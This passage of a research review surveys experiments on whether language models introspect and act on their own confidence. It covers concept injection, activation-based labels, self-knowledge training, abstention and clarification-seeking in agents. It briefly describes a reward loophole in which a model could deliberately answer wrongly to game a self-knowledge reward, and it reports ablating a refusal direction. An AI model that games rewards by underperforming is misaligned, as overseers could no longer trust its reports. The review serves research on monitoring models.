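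Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between condos or refrigerators, using randomly drawn weights for five attributes. The training data contained only the choices, never the weights. The model's reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. A model without this training reached only 0.10, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result. The model also couldn't infer the weights by rereading its choices, because it gave its reports in separate conversations. But it may have learned a fact such as "this buyer cares about ceiling height" during training and then recalled it, without monitoring its decisions as it made them.

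### Labelling one's own activations

A more direct approach is to ask models about their activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live readout of their brain activity and learn to regulate it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers run sentences through the model and record its activations. The sentences describe actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a baby that one hates her.
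2. They pick a direction in the space of activations. It may be the one that best separates moral from immoral sentences, or a principal component, which is a direction along which the activations vary a great deal.
3. They measure how far each sentence's activations lie along that direction and sort the sentences into two groups, which become the labels.
4. In a fresh prompt, the model sees labelled sentences and has to label new ones.

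Models did this well above chance. Since the labels come from activations, it looks as if the models had read their own activations.

Singh and colleagues show that a model need not read its own activations to predict labels computed from them. If the labels follow morality, a model can sort the sentences by whether they describe bad behaviour. To break this link, they shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction. The result was still a real direction in the model's activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. For labels based on principal components, they trained a simple classifier on the word representations that enter the model, before its first layer. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

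This undermines the original inference, but it doesn't show that models can't read their activations. An arbitrary direction is hard to report, and a person with good insight into their own doubts also couldn't report the firing of a random set of neurons. Singh and colleagues say that another version of the task might demonstrate privileged access.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a task about conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, for example that a person worked in London when the model had learned Paris. They measured how strongly each city showed up in the model's activations, sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the learned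 belief and 54 per cent for the false one. A classifier that received only the representations of the two names, without the sentence that created the conflict, got 50 and 55 per cent. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also injected a representation of the false belief into the model, and its predictions shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues think this shows that the representation affects the output, as representations in a model generally do, and not that the model monitors it.

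Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations, for instance by writing a sentence that would produce a given label. Here too, a model can succeed by writing about something immoral. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) repeats the test under conditions meant to require privileged access, and reports significant control in some settings across four open-weight models and three datasets. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) investigates where such control comes from by having a different model write the sentences in some runs. The second model has no direct access to the tested model's activations, so any success must come either from what the scores reveal about the sentences or from how the tested model processes text it didn't write.

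### Planting a concept

Concept injection avoids clues in the text by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector v that stands for bread. During a later, unrelated conversation, Lindsey added it to the activations h at one layer of the model:

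h ← h + α v

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before it had written the word.

These conditions matter because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread". If the model answers "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, that may only reflect the increased likelihood of writing the word. To report that something unusual is present, the model must also form a judgement about the disturbance.

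Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released models claimed an injection in any of 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, its detection rate stayed at 18 per cent, so it wasn't claiming detections just to have a reason to mention the injected concept. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its responses suggested awareness of the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

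Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary self-monitoring. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. An agent with this ability might notice an entry in its log that it didn't write.

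All these rates are for Claude models released up to August 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's strongest models. Results from open-weight models suggest that the rate depends heavily on the set-up. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection of earlier injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by adding a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Training also helps. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to name concepts that it had not been trained on. A low detection rate may therefore reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself more than what its activations contain.

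### Noticing an anomaly or noticing an injection

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can often tell that something has happened without being able to tell what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues ask what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials, so success can't show which of the two a model detects.

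They separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up constantly. This makes the trial unusual but adds no outside vector to the activations. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials and 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, also mistook gaslight trials for injections.

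A model with two options may pick "injection" for lack of a better answer, so Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third. In one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Gaslit the model in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

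The model detected most injections but attributed the irregularity to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. This supports the claim that its reports track irregularity in general. The table doesn't fit that claim perfectly, though, because the model treated more than half of the gaslight trials as normal. If it were simply detecting irregularity, it should arguably have reacted to a prompt stating that nothing matters except sushi.

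A model could fail this test and still be capable of introspection. Singh and colleagues grant that a model that does monitor its own states might detect their content without identifying where they came from, much as a person can notice a low mood without knowing its cause. They could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. They don't accuse Lindsey of claiming introspection in their strong sense, since Lindsey defines the ability by what it does.

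The strongest evidence that detection isn't a trivial artefact comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage circuit. In the later layers, "gate" features, which are recurring patterns of activity, push the model towards answering "No" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carriers" each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by returning the gates to their normal activity during injections, which cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no such effect, which counts against the idea that injections merely make a model agreeable.

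The circuit develops after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish every training stage, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but not after training only to imitate good answers. Further training also seems to limit the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Perhaps models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests.

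These findings meet the requirement for privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection, and they identify the internal route to the answer. They don't refute Singh and colleagues, because we would expect a general anomaly detector to have many carriers that respond to many kinds of disturbance and feed a common gate. Running gaslight prompts through the circuit would show whether it reacts to those as well. Macar and colleagues add that injection is highly artificial and that the circuit may not be involved in other kinds of introspection. Detecting an injected vector for "bread" would help the finance agent only if the same mechanism also responded to the agent's uncertainty about a currency.

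### Training a model to report what it knows

Knowledge is a more practical target, and Park and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained for it directly. They ask the model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knows the answer. The model thus can't judge its knowledge by looking at the answer it has just written. The pair of responses earns a reward:

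| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on whether the two responses agreed, a model could cheat by answering every question wrongly and always saying it doesn't know. Under this table, a model gains nothing by deliberately replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

Standard training adjusts a model by working backwards from a single output, which is awkward when the reward depends on two separate conversations. Park and colleagues instead make many copies of the model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, score every copy on both questions, move the original towards the changes that scored well, and repeat. They measure the result with a version of d′ that compares the rate of claims to know when the model's answer is right with the rate when its answer is wrong. Qwen2.5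 3B went from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). This doesn't show that the small model is better at self-monitoring than the large ones, because the measure isn't corrected for each model's trivia accuracy and only the small model had trained on this kind of question.

Because the training might have taught the model a trick that works for only one prompt, Park and colleagues tested it on a format not used in training, a single question with permission to reply "I don't know". The share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter model either answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 60 to 78 per cent. The improvement also carried over to other datasets and to languages other than English.

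It is harder to rule out that the model has learned which questions look familiar or easy. To test this, Park and colleagues used questions about invented events, published too recently for the model to have seen them. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the answers to half of them, then ran the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia only. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while accuracy stayed at about 51 per cent. The model couldn't have relied on general knowledge of the world, because the events never happened, or on practice at judging these questions, because it had none. It could still have used the wording of the questions if some invented facts are easier to learn or guess than others. A classifier given only the questions, like the one Singh and colleagues used, would show how much of the 0.65 can be reached without access to the model's internal state.

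## Whether agents act on what they know about themselves

The finance agent's doubt about a total is useful only if it changes what the agent does next. In the simplest case, the agent estimates how likely it is to be right, and a rule compares that estimate with a threshold to decide whether the agent answers, tries again, checks, hands the task over or stops. The model can apply the rule while writing, or the harness can apply it to the model's estimate. A bad decision can come from a wrong estimate or from a rule that ignores a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

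### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose a correct result earns R, a wrong one costs L, and declining costs nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, it should attempt the task only when

p · R > (1 − p) · L, which is the same as p > L / (R + L)

If success earns as much as failure costs, an agent should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If a wrong refund total costs three times what a right one earns, the threshold is 75 per cent. Declining often has a cost c too, such as an accountant's time, which lowers the threshold to (L − c) / (R + L), where R is what success earns and L is what failure costs.

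With t for the threshold L / (R + L), the expected gain from an attempt is (R + L)(p − t). An overconfident agent therefore loses money on every task whose true chance of success lies below t but whose estimated chance lies above it. Suppose the finance agent receives 100 requests, earns 1 for each correct total and loses 3 for each wrong one:

| Requests | True chance of success | Accurate estimate | Overconfident estimate | Expected gain if attempted |
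|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 on familiar tables | 90% | 90% | 95% | +24 |
| 60 on unfamiliar tables | 50% | 50% | 80% | −60 |

With accurate estimates, the agent attempts only the 40 familiar requests and gains 24, but with overconfident estimates it attempts all 100 and loses 36. Both sets of estimates rank the requests identically, so their AUROC is the same, but a fixed threshold also needs good calibration. A developer who knows how large the overconfidence is can restore the gain of 24 by raising the threshold to 85 per cent.

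### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models almost exactly this bargain. They first asked each model to predict its success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It saw the outcome of each contract it accepted. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. They ran 512 such sequences.

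Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective after failures, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The improvement came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling which ones they could fulfil. Even a modest ability to rank tasks raises profits once a model declines the ones it ranks lowest. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds on 70 per cent of those earns 20 cents per contract offered.

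No model lost its overconfidence completely. After a run of tasks of which they could solve only half, all of them still predicted success more than half the time on average. Yet their decisions were consistent with their predictions. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and these thresholds classified nearly all decisions correctly. The models were also risk-averse, which explains why a small drop in confidence led some of them to decline many more contracts. This evidence suggests that the models used a reasonable decision rule but applied it to overconfident estimates.

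This agreement was easier to achieve in the experiment than it would be in ordinary work. The model had to write its chance of success immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have just based the decision on that number. The prompt also told the model to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. The experiment shows that some models can use experience of failure within a session when told to, but it gives little evidence about whether they would do so unprompted.

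In the last experiment, ten models tried to repair real software in 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Their estimates did not reliably improve as they learned more about the problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then gradually rose on tasks they would fail too, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Most OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Reasoning models were no better than the others.

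*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents' confidence fell as they worked, but by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A harness that stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted successful runs about as often as failing ones.

Newer models still overestimate their chances of success before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its prediction, but by less than its success rate fell, so the overestimates grew to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

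### Allocating reasoning effort

An agent that has accepted a task must also decide how much effort to spend on it. By the formula above, raising the chance of success from p to p′ is worth (R + L)(p′ − p), so more reasoning is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the value of the resources it uses. Low confidence alone is no reason to think longer, because extra effort is wasted if the agent is almost certain to fail however long it works. The best candidates for extra effort are problems that the agent doubts it can solve but plausibly could.

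Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested whether models adjust their effort to their confidence. Nine models rated their confidence on 100 problems before attempting them and again after answering. In most models, accuracy rose with both ratings. Cao and colleagues then compared how long the models reasoned at low, medium and high confidence, and found no pattern common to all of them. Anthropic's models often reasoned less when confident, while several open-weight models reasoned more.

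The title overstates this result somewhat. A sensible policy would often use shorter reasoning on high-confidence problems, so Anthropic's models may be acting on their confidence to some extent. The comparison also can't show which low-confidence problems would have benefited from more effort. It does show that the models share no reliable tendency to work more on low-confidence problems.

Cao and colleagues therefore put the decision in the harness, which runs a loop around the model:

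1. The model rates how likely it is to know the answer, without trying to solve the problem.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier, trained on that model's ratings of the 100 problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, which might draw it back into the same mistake.
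5. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model picks one without seeing the confidence ratings.

The last step leaves out the ratings because they differ greatly between problems but hardly at all between attempts at the same problem. They therefore help to decide which problems need more effort, but not which attempt to trust.

With this loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 48.3 to 56.9 per cent on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. It made an average of 2.4 attempts per question, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. When it instead made four independent attempts at every question and a model chose among them, accuracy reached only 53.7 per cent, at $1.42 per question. Most of the loop's improvement came on questions where the first answer had low confidence, where accuracy rose from 16 to 42 per cent. On high-confidence questions,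 accuracy fell from 67 to 64 per cent.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from self-monitoring. In a smaller test on 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the classifier with random retries, keeping the average number of attempts the same. The full loop got 47.0 per cent right and random retries got 45.7, a difference far too small to be conclusive with so few questions. The ratings did help the loop decide when to stop. First answers it accepted were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent when it stopped at random. But much of the higher final accuracy could come from making more attempts and choosing among them.

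How well the method works also depends on the model. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed every check that Cao and colleagues set for using its ratings directly. The ratings Gemini 3 Flash gave before solving separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but their calibration error was 0.465, so the harness would have to correct them before using them.

### MIRROR and control from outside

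Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, follows self-knowledge from simple questions to decisions in agent tasks. The benchmark has eight experiments and tested 16 models, with about 250,000 individual evaluations. To avoid relying on one way of asking, it also lets models bet on answers, skip questions, choose between an easy and a hard question or call for help, and it counts hedging words in their ordinary replies. The experiments cover four levels:

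| Level | What it tests | What Wang found |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Whether confidence matches accuracy in eight areas, such as arithmetic and social reasoning | Calibration error from 0.083 to 0.526 |
| Transfer | Whether self-knowledge in one area shows up in tasks that need the skill without naming it | Very weak correlations, from 0.019 to 0.175 |
| Combination | Whether a model can predict its success on tasks that need two skills | Average confidence above 73% in every model, accuracy below 54% |
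| Self-regulation | Whether self-knowledge changes behaviour, including after feedback | Feedback on errors barely changed later bets in most models |

The result on combined tasks matters for agents because their work nearly always needs several skills. If the finance agent finds the right table 80 per cent of the time and converts the currency correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the two are independent, it gets both right only 56 per cent of the time. A model that judges its chance of completing the whole task by how easy each part looks will be overconfident.

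Wang also claims that every model is overconfident because every model has a positive "MIRROR gap". This claim is weak, because the gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely. The gap can't be negative, and it doesn't include the model's confidence.

The experiment closest to agent work uses 597 tasks, each with two parts that draw on different skills. A model can answer a part, use a tool or defer. Wang calls an area weak for a model if its accuracy there is below its own median, and counts how often the model goes ahead in a weak area and gets the answer wrong. The tasks come in four conditions:

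| Condition | Confident failures in weak areas |
|---|---|
| The model gets only the task | 60.0% |
| It also sees its own scores by area | 60.5% |
| It sees the scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside code enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores did not reduce these failures, though in a set of 11 models it raised the share of parts they passed on from 10 to 15 per cent. The instruction raised it to 24 per cent. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring, and that developers should enforce limits in the software around the model.

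The drop to 14.3 per cent overstates the benefit of outside control. The measure counts only parts that the model answers itself, so code that stops the model from answering in its weak areas lowers the figure almost by definition. Nearly 39 per cent of the handovers were unnecessary, because the model would not have failed on those parts. Many answers were also missing because of technical failures, and counting them as wrong shrinks the reduction in failures from about 73 to about 56 per cent.

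A better measure is how many parts end up correct, whoever answers them. In Wang's data, routing raised overall success from 37 to 47 per cent, even though the people and tools that took over were right only about half the time. They still improved the result because, as Wang's figures imply, the models alone would have got only about 30 per cent of the handed-over parts right. With helpers who were right 80 per cent of the time, overall success would reach 62 per cent. An outside rule therefore helps, but far less than the fall in confident failures suggests, and it hands over about half the work.

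### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reach a more favourable conclusion about control. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 factual questions with four answer options and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Because they measured confidence when abstaining wasn't an option, it couldn't merely reflect a decision to abstain.

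GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its earlier confidence, measured from token probabilities, predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty or features of its wording did. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. For all four models, adding stated confidence improved the predictions, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

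To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3, much as Lindsey did to inject concepts. They took the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly, and added or subtracted it at different strengths. Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions with its activations unaltered, 66.5 per cent with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

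This shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore partly encode a tendency to pick the fifth option, and adding it would then change abstention directly. Their analysis of how the intervention works has the same problem, because it measures the shift in confidence partly by the probability of abstaining. The predictions from the earlier round avoid this problem, but they show only a correlation.

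In a further test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, as they should, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. At a threshold of about 46 per cent, it abstained half the time even when it was 80 per cent confident.

Acting on confidence also improved accuracy only a little. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent. In Gemma, even a probe of the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. A signal can therefore strongly influence an agent's decisions without predicting its errors well.

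### How both sets of results can hold

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. Kumaran and colleagues warned their models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it is "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have one. This wording encourages models to consider their uncertainty. Even then, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 per cent of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. In the threshold test, Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers had tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and chosen the one that worked best. Wang's models also became more careful when told to act on their scores. Many models seem able to base decisions on their confidence, but whether they do depends heavily on the instructions. The evidence for this report's INITIATIVE criterion is weak.

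Whether a model acts on its confidence probably also depends on the kind of decision. A model that chooses between four answers and "abstain" does so at a single token, where a signal of doubt can directly affect the choice. The length of its reasoning emerges over thousands of tokens, and the model doesn't have to stop at any point to weigh its confidence against the extra tokens that continuing would take.

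Poor monitoring can also look like poor control. If a model believes it has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at a task that it fails half the time, going ahead is the right decision by its own estimate whenever the minimum chance required is below 73 per cent. This may explain some of the failures that Wang attributes to control, since the same models were very overconfident about combined tasks. They failed as often when they were shown their real scores, which counts against this as a full explanation. But an average score for an area doesn't tell a model whether a particular question is one of the hard ones. A model also has no doubt to act on if it approves its own error, and *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, found that highly accurate models routinely do this, in a comparison of 12 leading models and 460 people.

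A developer can tell the two faults apart by asking for the agent's confidence in a separate conversation, so that giving it can't affect the decision. The developer can then apply the attempt-or-decline rule to those estimates and calculate the profit the agent would have made by following them. If that profit is much higher than the actual profit, the agent is ignoring useful doubts, and a rule in the harness should help. If following the estimates would have lost just as much, as with the finance agent that attempts all 100 requests, the estimates need correcting first.

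## Noticing missing information and asking or searching for it

Some doubts remain however long an agent thinks. Suppose an accountant asks the finance agent for last quarter's refunds, and the company's financial quarters start a month later than calendar quarters. The accountant knows which kind of quarter they mean, but the request doesn't say. The agent can't settle this by reasoning, so it has to ask the accountant or look for the answer elsewhere. Doing this well takes six steps, and an agent can fail at any of them even if it would manage the rest:

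| Step | How the finance agent can fail |
|---|---|
| Detect that something is missing | It assumes calendar quarters without noticing that there is a choice |
| Identify what is missing | It senses a gap but asks how to round the total |
| Choose a source | It searches the database for something only the accountant knows |
| Phrase the request | It asks "Can you give me more details?" and gets nothing useful |
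| Use the reply | It learns that the accountant means financial quarters but still queries calendar dates |
| Stop | It goes on to ask about details that wouldn't change the total |

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask a question if the answer is likely to improve its next action by enough to justify the time it takes the other person to reply. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the accountant means calendar quarters and a 30 per cent chance that they mean financial quarters. A correct total scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question deducts 0.1 for the accountant's time. If the agent acts on the more likely reading, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks, it will get the total right and score 0.9, so it should ask. If the chances are 95 and 5 per cent, the expected score for acting is 0.95 and the score for asking is still 0.9, so it should act without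 asking.

Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. An agent with beliefs b can expect the value of its best available action,

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where θ is a possible meaning of the request, b(θ) is its probability, and U(θ, a) is how good action a is if the user means θ. The value of asking question q is then

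VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

where y is a possible answer and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent asks the most valuable question, after subtracting its cost, and acts if no question is worth its cost. In the example, the question is worth 0.3 when the chances are 70 and 30 per cent, but only 0.05 when they are 95 and 5.

Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this rule accounts for the stakes. If a wrong total scores −3, acting with 95 per cent confidence yields only 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, and the agent should ask after all. The rule also ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer. If both kinds of quarter contain the same refunds, asking has no benefit, however unsure the agent is.

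*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. Suppose the accountant can spot a wrong total and correct the agent at the same cost of 0.1. Acting first then has that cost only 30 per cent of the time and yields 0.97, which is better than asking. This holds only if the wrong total does no harm before the accountant sees it.

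To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues have the model list possible meanings with probabilities, simulate the user's answers to several possible questions, and estimate how each answer would change those probabilities. Their test tasks included guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, worth 10 points. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on these two tasks combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

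Overconfidence is a problem here, as it is with the rule for attempting tasks, because an agent that is too sure of its interpretation will act when it should ask. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only when both are asked.

### Solving a problem and spotting what it lacks

An agent might fail to ask the right question because it doesn't understand the problem well enough to solve it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) is a test that can rule this out. It takes solvable problems in logic, planning and school mathematics and removes one necessary fact from each. For example, one problem asks how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, but doesn't say how many she had. The model has to pick from a list the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly in 91 per cent of mathematics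 word problems, but in only 50 per cent of logic problems and 42 per cent of planning problems.

The researchers then kept only the problems that a model could solve in at least one complete version. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve all 1,150 logic problems, but it picked the right question for only 37 per cent of them. A simple search program that worked backwards from the goal through up to ten steps found the right question in 99.8 per cent of cases. In planning, restricting the test to solvable problems raised Gemini's accuracy from 47 to 54 per cent, so part of its difficulty there came from planning itself. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later tests show a similar gap between solving problems and picking the right question.

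*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents on 210 questions, each of which fits both an obscure thing and a popular one. The correct answer is always the obscure one, but only a simulated user knows the details that distinguish it, and this user answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5 scored 67.9 per cent when given these details at the start, but 13.7 per cent when it had to ask for them. The low score is partly by design, because Deng and colleagues rewrote questions that several models could answer without asking. Letting the user reply freely raised GPT-5's score only to 25.7 per cent, so the restriction to yes or no explains only some of the gap. Deng and colleagues also cite UserBench, an earlier test with vague goals, in which agents uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of users' preferences by asking.

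Models failed this test in different ways. GPT-5 answered after asking little or nothing in 70.5 per cent of its failures. Claude Sonnet 4 searched and asked questions but still chose the wrong candidate in 87.8 per cent of its failures. GPT-4o mini asked a question in 74 per cent of its turns but got only 7 per cent of the answers right. GPT-5's main problem was therefore deciding when to ask, while the other two gained little from asking.

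More recent models still have this difficulty. In a test by Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, an agent plans such things as rides or staff shifts from incomplete records, and a simulated operator knows what has changed today. One hidden fact might be that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. A solver calculates which facts change the best plan, and many of these have a "twin" that sounds just as important but changes nothing, such as a new return time for vehicle 2. Plans receive a loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. These are the results for the first plan in each of 43 tasks:

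| Model | Questions per task | Impossible plans when it had to ask | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. On the larger tasks, they learned twins at least as often as useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on most of these but learned only 37 per cent of the useful facts, so its problem there was choosing what to ask.

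It can be hard to tell which missing facts matter. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so an agent that asked about the price would expect less profit but make the same plan.

The operator in this test answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" A helpful dispatcher might well answer that question, so the test probably understates how well agents would do with such a person. But people can also be less forthcoming than ordinary simulated users. When 19 participants played the operator, 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 per cent for a language model in the same role. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted their simulated operator to reply more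 like the participants.

An agent can also ask the right question and then fail to use the answer. *SWE-Clar* (2026) separates these failures in software projects by giving two scores, one from questions about what the client wants and the other from tests of the finished program. An agent that scores well on the first and badly on the second learned the requirements but didn't turn them into working software. *SWE-Clar*'s instructions require the agent to clarify critical details, and Tang and colleagues tell theirs to ask before planning, so neither test can show whether an agent would ask without being told to.

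### Asking without an instruction to ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how ten models respond when told to answer a question and when told to judge whether it is ambiguous. One of the questions was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of ambiguous questions when told to judge them. When told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

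The models may be less able to recognize ambiguity than the title suggests. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, so their success may partly reflect a tendency to give that answer. The models are also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

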